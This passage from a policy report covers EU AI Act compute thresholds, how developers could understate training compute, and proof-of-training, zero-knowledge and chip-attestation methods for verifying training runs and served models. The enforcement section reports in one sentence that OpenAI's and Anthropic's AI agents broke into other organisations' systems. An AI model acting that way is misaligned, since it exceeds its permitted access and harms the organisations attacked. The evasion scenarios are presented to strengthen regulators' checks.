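| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded answers | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | no |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Training reward models and other helper models | no |
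| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |
| Evaluations and safety testing | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

This count is narrower than the one Casper and colleagues proposed, and the exception for teacher models is the easiest to exploit. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 6×10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 7×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the teacher's training used nine times the threshold. If the developer never releases the teacher, it may not have to notify the Commission about the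 teacher either, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release.

Developers have to count every operation equally, whatever the number format. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. If a developer honestly reports 9×10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be between 6.3×10^24 and 1.17×10^25. The guidelines show how the Commission will apply the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

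### Enforcement in late 2026

In June 2026, shortly before enforcement began, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the package as mostly a way to buy time. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the amendments postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule, and older models get the same extra year as they do for the data summaries.

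The Commission can now request information, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. As with the data summaries, it can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, including for supplying false information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE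 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how customers use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute or a compute figure that a developer has reported to the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to give their compute.

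Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman has threatened strong measures, including recalls in extreme cases. But the Commission has few people to investigate with. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. They also handle cyberattacks and other incidents that have already happened, which leaves them less time to check compute.

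### Testing the tenfold alarm

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a tenfold gap between the hardware and parameter estimates as a warning sign. Suppose a developer used 2×10^25 FLOP but reported 9×10^24, and falsified only the parameter estimate. The accurate hardware estimate would be 2.2 times as high, well below the tenfold threshold. Even a run of 9×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, could be reported as 9×10^24 without exceeding the threshold.

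The Commission's own error margin allows a much tighter limit. If the true figure is T and both estimates are within 30%, the lowest honest estimate is T/1.3 and the highest is T/0.7. The largest honest gap is therefore

1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.9.

This is close to the factor of two that earlier research found between the two methods. A twofold limit would narrowly catch the developer in the example. It would not have flagged Llama 3.1 70B, whose estimates of 6.3×10^24 and 1.0×10^25 FLOP differ by a factor of 1.6. Both would be within 30% of a true value of 8×10^24. It would have flagged Llama 3.1 8B, whose estimates differ almost threefold with no sign of bad faith. A mismatch of more than twofold is therefore a good reason to ask for records, but it doesn't prove that a developer lied.

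A developer could also pass the twofold test without falsifying its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 2×10^25 FLOP takes about 14 million H100 hours. If the developer reports all those hours but claims a utilisation of 20%, the low end of the usual range, the hardware estimate falls to 1.0×10^25 FLOP, only 11% above the false parameter estimate.

Utilisation therefore needs its own evidence. Engineers usually calculate it from tokens processed per second and operations per token. If a developer uses its false token count in this calculation, the two estimates will agree automatically, because the hardware estimate then reduces to the parameter estimate. A regulator could avoid this by measuring the speed of the training code on the same type of chip. With measured utilisation and complete chip logs, a limit of around 1.3 seems realistic, since the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differed by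 16% before any corrections.

The regulator also needs a stricter rule near the threshold, where small errors matter most. It could ask for full records whenever either estimate, raised by 30%, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer would then have to report less than 7.7×10^24 FLOP to avoid this request. False figures that are consistent with each other would still pass all of these limits, so the regulator needs evidence from other people and companies.

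### Evidence from outside the developer

Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In the example, the bill would show 14 million H100 hours, while a run of 9×10^24 FLOP needs only 6.3 million. But the bill sets only an upper limit on the run, because the developer could attribute the other 7.7 million hours to experiments or to serving customers. Erben and colleagues propose narrowing the estimate with records of data traffic, since thousands of chips communicate closely during a large training run.

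The legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand data from cloud companies, and around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies, or own the data centre itself, as Google does. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies to send records as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers, but dishonest ones could decline to take part.

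Electricity use offers another check on chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, the true run in the example would use 9.8 gigawatt-hours and the declared one 4.4, before cooling and other equipment. A meter reading for a data centre used only for that run would easily show the difference. The energy figure in the developer's documentation may not show it, because Annex XI lets a developer that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from the computing resources, and an estimate based on false chip-hours will match them.

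Benchmark scores don't depend on the developer's records. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. However, Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, the same as the understatement in the example. Scores might help expose a developer that understates its compute tenfold, but a twofold understatement would look like ordinary estimation error or the effect of a better training method.

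To find undeclared runs, the regulator has to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of large clusters. They cite a US rule that covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, which has a fiftieth of that speed, could reach it in about 143 days. To find every run above the threshold, regulators would therefore have to map much smaller clusters than the US rule covered.

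An employee may be the most practical source, since anyone who worked on a training run could know whether it took 6 million chip-hours or 14 million. EU whistleblower law applies to breaches of the AI Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. It is less clear how well EU law can protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal or a lawsuit. Tips are also unpredictable, so the regulator can't treat the absence of one as confirmation that a developer's figure is correct.

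### US laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. Developers of such models have to publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but it would not necessarily protect an employee who reported that a developer had filed false information with the EU.

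New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on large computing clusters and on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a replacement. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

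| Rule | Threshold | Does the developer have to report its compute? | Is there a way to check the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | yes | document requests, model evaluations and fines |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | no | no specific procedure |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | no | no specific procedure |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | training activities and large clusters | no specific procedure |

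In both states, developers in effect decide for themselves whether a model is covered. California could investigate and sue if its attorney general suspected that a company had wrongly treated a model as too small to be covered, but nobody has to file a compute figure that would raise that suspicion.

### Whether compute should remain the trigger

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is a bigger problem for the state laws than for the European one. If the statement is right, California's SB 53 doesn't require a release report for those models, however capable they are. A company that has trained one larger model still has to meet the law's general duties. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and this threshold is an obvious one to update.

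The basic objection to compute thresholds is that better methods make them obsolete. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 could be matched with about 1.1×10^25 in 2026, and an equally capable model would fall below the European threshold soon after. Later training can also add skills with very little compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a retrained version of Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its later training took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly one 80,000th of the base model's compute, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A model can also do better by using more compute on each answer after release, which doesn't count as training.

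CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects on legal grounds that the thresholds break with the Act's original principle of technological neutrality. Under that principle, a developer's duties depended on how people used a system rather than how engineers built it.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the alternatives have worse problems. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training begins. Benchmark scores come only afterwards, and developers can deliberately train a model to score badly. A threshold based on cost would depend on chip prices and on what the developer includes. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million, but at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100 hour that much compute costs $14 million. Revenue, which SB 53 uses alongside compute,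 is much easier to audit, but a threshold based on revenue alone would miss a small company with a dangerous model and include large companies with harmless ones.

The level of the threshold is also disputed. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They worried about how many models the lower threshold would cover, and their projections of the number that would exceed it between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That concern is reasonable, since the evaluation unit has 36 people. But if Anthropic's statement is accurate, the higher threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026.

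The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also harder to evade. Nesov's revised estimate for Opus 4 was 7.3×10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute. To get such a model below 10^25, a developer would have to understate its compute more than sevenfold, which is difficult to hide from cloud companies and employees. If the threshold were 10^26, the developer could report the true figure and still fall below it. The EU would do better to keep 10^25 as a first filter and exempt models that turn out to be unremarkable. The Commission can designate capable models below the threshold individually, without establishing how much compute they took.

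## Proving a training run by repeating parts of it

Bills and power readings let a regulator check a developer's compute figure only from the outside. A cooperative developer could instead open its training files and let the verifier repeat some of the training. Anyone who has the same starting parameters, data and code should get almost the same parameters as the developer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned this idea into a protocol called proof of training data. If a developer has falsified 5% of a run, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts has about a 95% chance of exposing the fraud.

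### Proof-of-learning

The idea began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, reasoned that someone who trained a model can produce a log of the training, while a thief who copied the finished parameters cannot. The log contains checkpoints saved during training and identifies the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the updates, measures the distance between the result and the logged checkpoint, and accepts the log if the distance is below a threshold.

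The threshold can't be zero, because even honest repeats differ slightly. Later papers showed that a dishonest developer could produce a false log that passed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several such results and attributes the weakness partly to the numerical differences between honest repeats.

Proof-of-learning was also too weak for a regulator's purposes. It only had to stop cheats who spend less on computing than honest training would cost, such as a thief trying to save money. A company hiding a large training run might be willing to pay more than that for a convincing false record.

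### The 2023 protocol, step by step

Choi and colleagues' protocol has five steps.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the data and computes a hash of every item. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The developer combines these hashes with a number of its own choice to get a seed.
2. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
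3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments.
4. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier a transcript consisting of the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, runs cheap tests on every segment and repeats a few segments in full.

The seed makes it hard for a developer to invent a harmless data set after training a model. Changing even one item in the data set changes the starting parameters and the data order, so the old checkpoints no longer match.

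The cheap tests use the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and then partly forgets it. The verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text.

Suppose the held-out texts average 3.0 bits per token throughout, and the loss on one training text falls from 3.0 to 2.8 during a segment. Memorisation of that text then rises from 0 to 0.2. If the transcript is accurate, memorisation of each segment's texts should rise most during that segment. Checking this is much easier than membership inference on a finished model, because the verifier has the checkpoints from just before and after the segment and can average over many texts. Testing 1% of the texts adds computing equal to 1.3% of the original run.

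Repeating a segment is a stronger test but costs as much as training it did. The verifier calculates

error = distance between the repeated and declared checkpoints / average distance of the two from the segment's start.

If both checkpoints are 100 units from the start and 2 units from each other, the error is 2%. The verifier sets the limit on this error by measuring how far apart honest repeats end up.

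### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. The run took about 6.5×10^18 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost 6 million times as much. They then falsified the transcript in four ways.

| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined after the ninth checkpoint | The parameters jumped at the join, and the later model had no memory of the earlier texts |
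| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The memorisation pattern was missing |
| Undeclared data in one segment (50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% more in the form of computer code) | The parameters changed unusually much, and repeating the segment gave a different result |
| Part of a segment's text left out (5%, 50% or 95%) | Too many of the declared texts showed no rise in memorisation |

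Undeclared data matters most to a regulator, because leaving data undeclared could hide both compute and forbidden sources. The memorisation test can't detect it, since the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added in only a few segments, and that they can't yet detect copyright violations.

The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested (1 billion parameters), but weaker near the end of training. The test based on it is also a heuristic, which a determined cheat may get around. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *OVIG* that a manipulated run passed the memorisation test in at least one setting and proof-of-learning in at least one setting. The repeated segments are therefore the strongest evidence in the protocol.

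### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 5% and n = 60, this gives 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The verifier must choose the segments only after the developer has committed to the checkpoints, for example by publishing their hashes. Otherwise the developer could make sure the chosen segments are honest.

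The cost depends on how finely the checkpoints divide the run. The table assumes 10,000 segments of equal length.

| Share of false segments | Chance that 60 repeats catch one | Repeats needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those repeats as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 45% | 294 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,588 | 26% |

For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 60 of 10,000 segments would take about 185,000 chip-hours and cost about $370,000 at $2 per chip-hour. When a run is divided into only 18 segments, as in the GPT-2 experiment, each segment is 5.6% of the run, and the verifier would have to repeat 17 of them to have a 94% chance of finding a single false one.

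Shorter segments take less compute to check, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. One checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 take 8,100 terabytes. Repeating a segment also requires the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter, which usually takes up more space than the parameters. If the run is exactly repeatable, the developer can keep only hashes of most checkpoints and recreate the files on request.

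Random sampling is better at detecting understated compute than at detecting small additions to the data. A developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP and declared 9×10^24 has to hide more than half of its training. If it spread the hidden work through the run, nearly every repeat would fail. If it put all the hidden work in one segment, 60 random repeats would probably miss it, but the parameters would jump there, so the verifier could choose to repeat that segment. Adding a single novel to the data causes no such jump, and if the novel appears in one segment out of 10,000, 60 random repeats have a 0.6% chance of including that segment.

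### Why identical runs give different numbers

Computers round after nearly every operation on decimal numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which the chip rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

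AI chips split long sums among thousands of units that work in parallel. The order of addition, which can slightly change the result, depends on the design of the chip, the number of chips sharing the work and sometimes on which unit finishes first. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so small differences carry forward and can grow.

One response is to measure the normal differences and tolerate them. Su and colleagues repeated the same honest training on different chips and recorded how much the gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each parameter, differed. Their method, OVIG, rejects a segment only if its difference is larger than those they recorded. It caught every attack they tried, and on a Qwen3 model it added 14.3% to the computation.

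A tolerance can also make honest developers fail. Su and colleagues report false rejection rates of up to almost 0.5% with fixed training settings. If each repeated segment had a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, an honest developer would fail at least one of 60 repeats 26% of the time. A single failed segment should therefore lead to more repeats rather than a fine.

### Making training exactly repeatable

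The alternative is to remove the differences. Srivastava and colleagues performed each calculation in a more precise format than the model needed and then rounded the result, which erases most tiny disagreements. Rounding fails in borderline cases. If the developer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip for a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 23-million-parameter image model.

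When repeating a training step gives identical results, the two sides can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. They can find the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, which takes 17 comparisons for a run of 80,000 steps. A judge then has to repeat only that step. But the auditor first has to retrain the whole model, so this procedure is better suited to a serious dispute than to routine checks.

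The most complete demonstration so far comes from Gensyn, a company that builds systems for decentralised AI training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Gensyn's software performs every sum in a fixed order and records a hash of the model's state at every step. Anyone can download the data and code, repeat a step on a single ordinary computer, even one with an Apple chip, and get exactly the same numbers. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the 80,957 steps into about 810 segments, so repeating 60 segments redoes 7.4% of the run.

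Making the training exactly repeatable made it about five times slower than with ordinary software on the same machines. Utilisation was about 5%, compared with 27% for the ordinary version. At that speed, preparing for an inspection costs far more than the inspection itself, and a company won't pay $310 million for a checkable version of a $62 million training run.

Making training repeatable slows it much less if the verifier uses the same type of chip as the developer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Some developers already accept such a slowdown for their own reasons. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is repeatable from end to end. NVIDIA published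 a technical post on repeatable pretraining at scale in October 2026, cited in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026).

Getting exactly the same results on different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from a model's main multiplication steps on three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for running a model, not training one. For now, a verifier without the developer's type of chip has to accept either results that match only within a tolerance or something like Gensyn's fivefold slowdown.

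### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Repeating a segment means showing the verifier its data and parameters. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, define the goal as proving that a committed model came from correct training on a committed data set, without revealing anything else about either. (A commitment, such as a hash, fixes a file's contents without disclosing them.)

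The developer writes the calculation as a huge set of equations that link every intermediate number, and commits to all the numbers. The verifier then uses random challenges to test whether the equations hold. For example, a training step contains many long sums, and a technique called sumcheck can test a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds, each of which halves the problem. A developer that altered any of the numbers would almost certainly fail. The verifier can check the proof in seconds, but producing it is extremely slow.

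The record for the largest model in a training proof depends on what counts as training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but those parameters stayed frozen, and training changed only small add-on tables. Systems that prove updates to every parameter, such as Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) and *zkDL* (2023), have reached only about 10 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times larger than that. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reached 13 billion parameters, but despite its name, it proves how well a committed model predicts texts that an auditor chooses afterwards, not how the model was trained.

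| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| *zkLoRA* | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion (frozen) | 249 seconds, plus 554 for the commitments |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's loss on a chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the parts it covers |

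The networks and hardware differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. The paper explains that the proof has to cover every intermediate value and uses exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips handle much less efficiently than their usual rounded decimals. This arithmetic also weakens the result, because the proof covers a whole-number imitation of the training step, not the exact operations the chips performed.

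Proving the whole Llama 3.1 405B run would cost about $62 billion if the proof cost 1,000 times as much as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead for frontier training, which would raise the cost to $31 trillion.

Sampling could make such proofs affordable. If proving a step costs 1,000 times as much as running it, proving 60 random steps of a million-step run would add 6% to the cost of the run. This estimate is optimistic, because the thousandfold figure comes from fine-tuning, and there is far more to prove in full training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system based on random challenges that would check the chips' actual rounded arithmetic. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, not counting the proofs, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away.

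These figures are mostly projections, because nobody has built the complete system. It would need independent devices to record the traffic between machines, since without them a developer could commit to the results of calculations it never ran. It also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers later in training. Reinforcement learning makes up much of the training of reasoning models.

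### What a verified transcript establishes

A regulator can learn most of what it wants to know about a training run from a verified transcript of that run. The verifier can count the parameters in any checkpoint and the tokens in the data files, then calculate the training compute from those two numbers. Repeating segments on the same type of chip also lets the verifier measure the utilisation needed for the hardware estimate.

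The transcript may leave out training that came before the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, warns that a developer could train on private data first and declare only the later training. The seed prevents this for a model that supposedly started from random parameters. But many models start from an earlier model, as DeepSeek-R1 did from V3, and the verifier then needs a transcript of every earlier stage, back to a random start.

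Teacher models are harder to trace. Text that a teacher wrote looks like any other text in the data files, and the transcript doesn't include the operations that produced it. A verifier could therefore confirm a student model's compute without learning its teacher's compute. European rules don't count the teacher's compute, but a treaty meant to limit capable models probably should.

The data files would show whether *Sandman Slim* was among the training texts, something that tests of the finished model could not show. But a verifier would also need receipts and download logs to tell whether the developer had bought the book or downloaded it from LibGen, the difference that mattered in Judge Alsup's ruling.

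Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in the 2023 protocol. The model generates its own training text during training, so the developer can't hash the data in advance. Exact repeatability could help here too. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a reinforcement-learning run on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in which the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model on them produce identical numbers. The developers wanted more stable training, but a verifier could use the same property to regenerate the answers and check them against the record.

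Like the compute formulas, a transcript can't reveal a run that the developer never declared.

### Who could be trusted with the weights

Choi and colleagues' verifier sees the parameters, the data and the code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format fits on a portable drive, and a thief who took a closed model of that size could run it without paying for its training. The data might also contain users' conversations or licensed text that the developer isn't allowed to share.

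*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests that the trust could do the checking itself or hire outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy. Financial auditors work under such a duty, and Anthropic accepted a similar arrangement when METR spent eleven weeks inside the company. Legal penalties are less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, and every extra organisation that holds a copy gives it another target.

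Inspectors could instead work where the files already are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. When the verifier picks a segment, the developer loads the files onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the training. The verifier learns whether the segment passed but never sees the raw data. The cluster could be fairly small. Ignoring delays from moving files, 1,024 H100s would repeat 60 of 10,000 segments of the Llama run in about a week.

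Choi and colleagues suggest another option for a verifier without enough chips. The developer repeats the chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, and the verifier checks one of the shorter pieces between checkpoints. A segment of 1,000 steps could become 100 pieces of ten steps. The verifier would still need a place to run those ten steps and access to the parameters at the start and end.

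Within one country, a licensed auditor working in the developer's building is probably good enough, because the courts can punish a leak and the developer can search the auditor's bags. Rival governments have no common court, and each would suspect the other of tampering with the trusted cluster to copy the model or get false segments accepted. They could buy the chips from a neutral supplier, let each side pick machines at random to take apart, and destroy the storage after every inspection. Zero-knowledge proofs would make most of this unnecessary once they are ready, but rivals that want an agreement before then will need a building that both sides can guard.

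## Chips that sign a record of what they ran

A verified transcript shows how a developer trained a model, but not whether customers get that model when they use the API. The developer, or a company that resells access, may be running a different one. Outsiders can try to detect a substitution by comparing answers, but they often miss small changes. Some AI chips can sign a report on the software they are running, and a developer could use these reports to tie each answer to a particular model. Signed reports on training compute would need hardware that is still at the research stage.

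### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The score put Maverick second, but it came from an "experimental chat version", not the version Meta released for download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. These ranks exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because many models had similar scores.

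LMArena had no explicit rule against customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that LMArena was updating its policies. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

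Outsiders could compare the LMArena entry with the Llama 4 they had downloaded. If the model had been closed, they would have had only Meta's description.

### Testing served models by their answers

Many companies run Meta's open models and sell access through their own APIs. They can save money by compressing a model, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Compression changes the answers slightly, and customers may not know the model has been compressed.

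Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. An auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The same model gives different answers each time, so the auditor has to compare the two sets as a whole. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where the text matches, and then calculates

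distance = average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 × average matches between the sets.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the API answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers within each set match in two word positions, but answers from different sets match in 0.5 positions on average. The distance is 2 + 2 − (2 × 0.5) = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to 0. To judge whether 3 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance that large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

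In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one Llama model, and 11 failed to match Meta's weights. Those 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. The test has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so fewer than one of the 31 would be expected to fail by chance. Each test cost less than $1. Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and the team has published its code.

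A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. A provider may have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark or made a mistake in the settings. Some of the differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Small changes are harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to models compressed to 8 bits per parameter. It detected the compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which was the false-alarm rate. The test did better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by sending only a fifth of requests to the compressed version. Gao and colleagues had reported a median detection rate of 77.4%, but that figure also covered 4-bit compression and watermarks. Cai and colleagues also trained four text classifiers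 to tell compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers were 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing.

Cruder substitutions are easier to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. All these methods need trustworthy answers from the real model for comparison. A regulator that has tested a closed model could save the model's answers for this purpose, but the provider might recognise the regulator's prompts and send only those to the approved version.

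### How a chip signs a report

In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running, which a verifier anywhere can check instead of guessing from a model's answers. Attestation on NVIDIA's H100 takes five steps, according to NVIDIA and a user's post on its developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

1. NVIDIA burns a different secret key into each chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the public one.
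2. The chip measures the software it loads by computing hashes of its firmware and driver.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together.
5. The verifier checks that the certificate comes from NVIDIA and is still valid, that the signature is correct, and that the hashes match NVIDIA's published values for genuine software.

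Suppose the verifier sends the number 4817. An operator that has installed altered software since yesterday might try to send yesterday's genuine report. But that report contains yesterday's number, perhaps 3302, and the operator can't change it to 4817 without invalidating the signature.

The H100's report identifies the driver and firmware but not the model. To identify the model, the developer also needs attestation from the server's main processor, which can sign a hash of the program that loads and runs the model. That program can hash the model's parameters and add the result to the report. If the program's code is public, a verifier can confirm that it hashes the same parameters it uses to answer customers. The hidden instructions that a provider adds to each prompt need a hash too, since they can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

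Attestation is part of what NVIDIA calls confidential computing. The chips and processor encrypt the data passing between them and block the machine's operator from reading it. Companies mostly buy this for privacy, for example to process medical records on rented machines.

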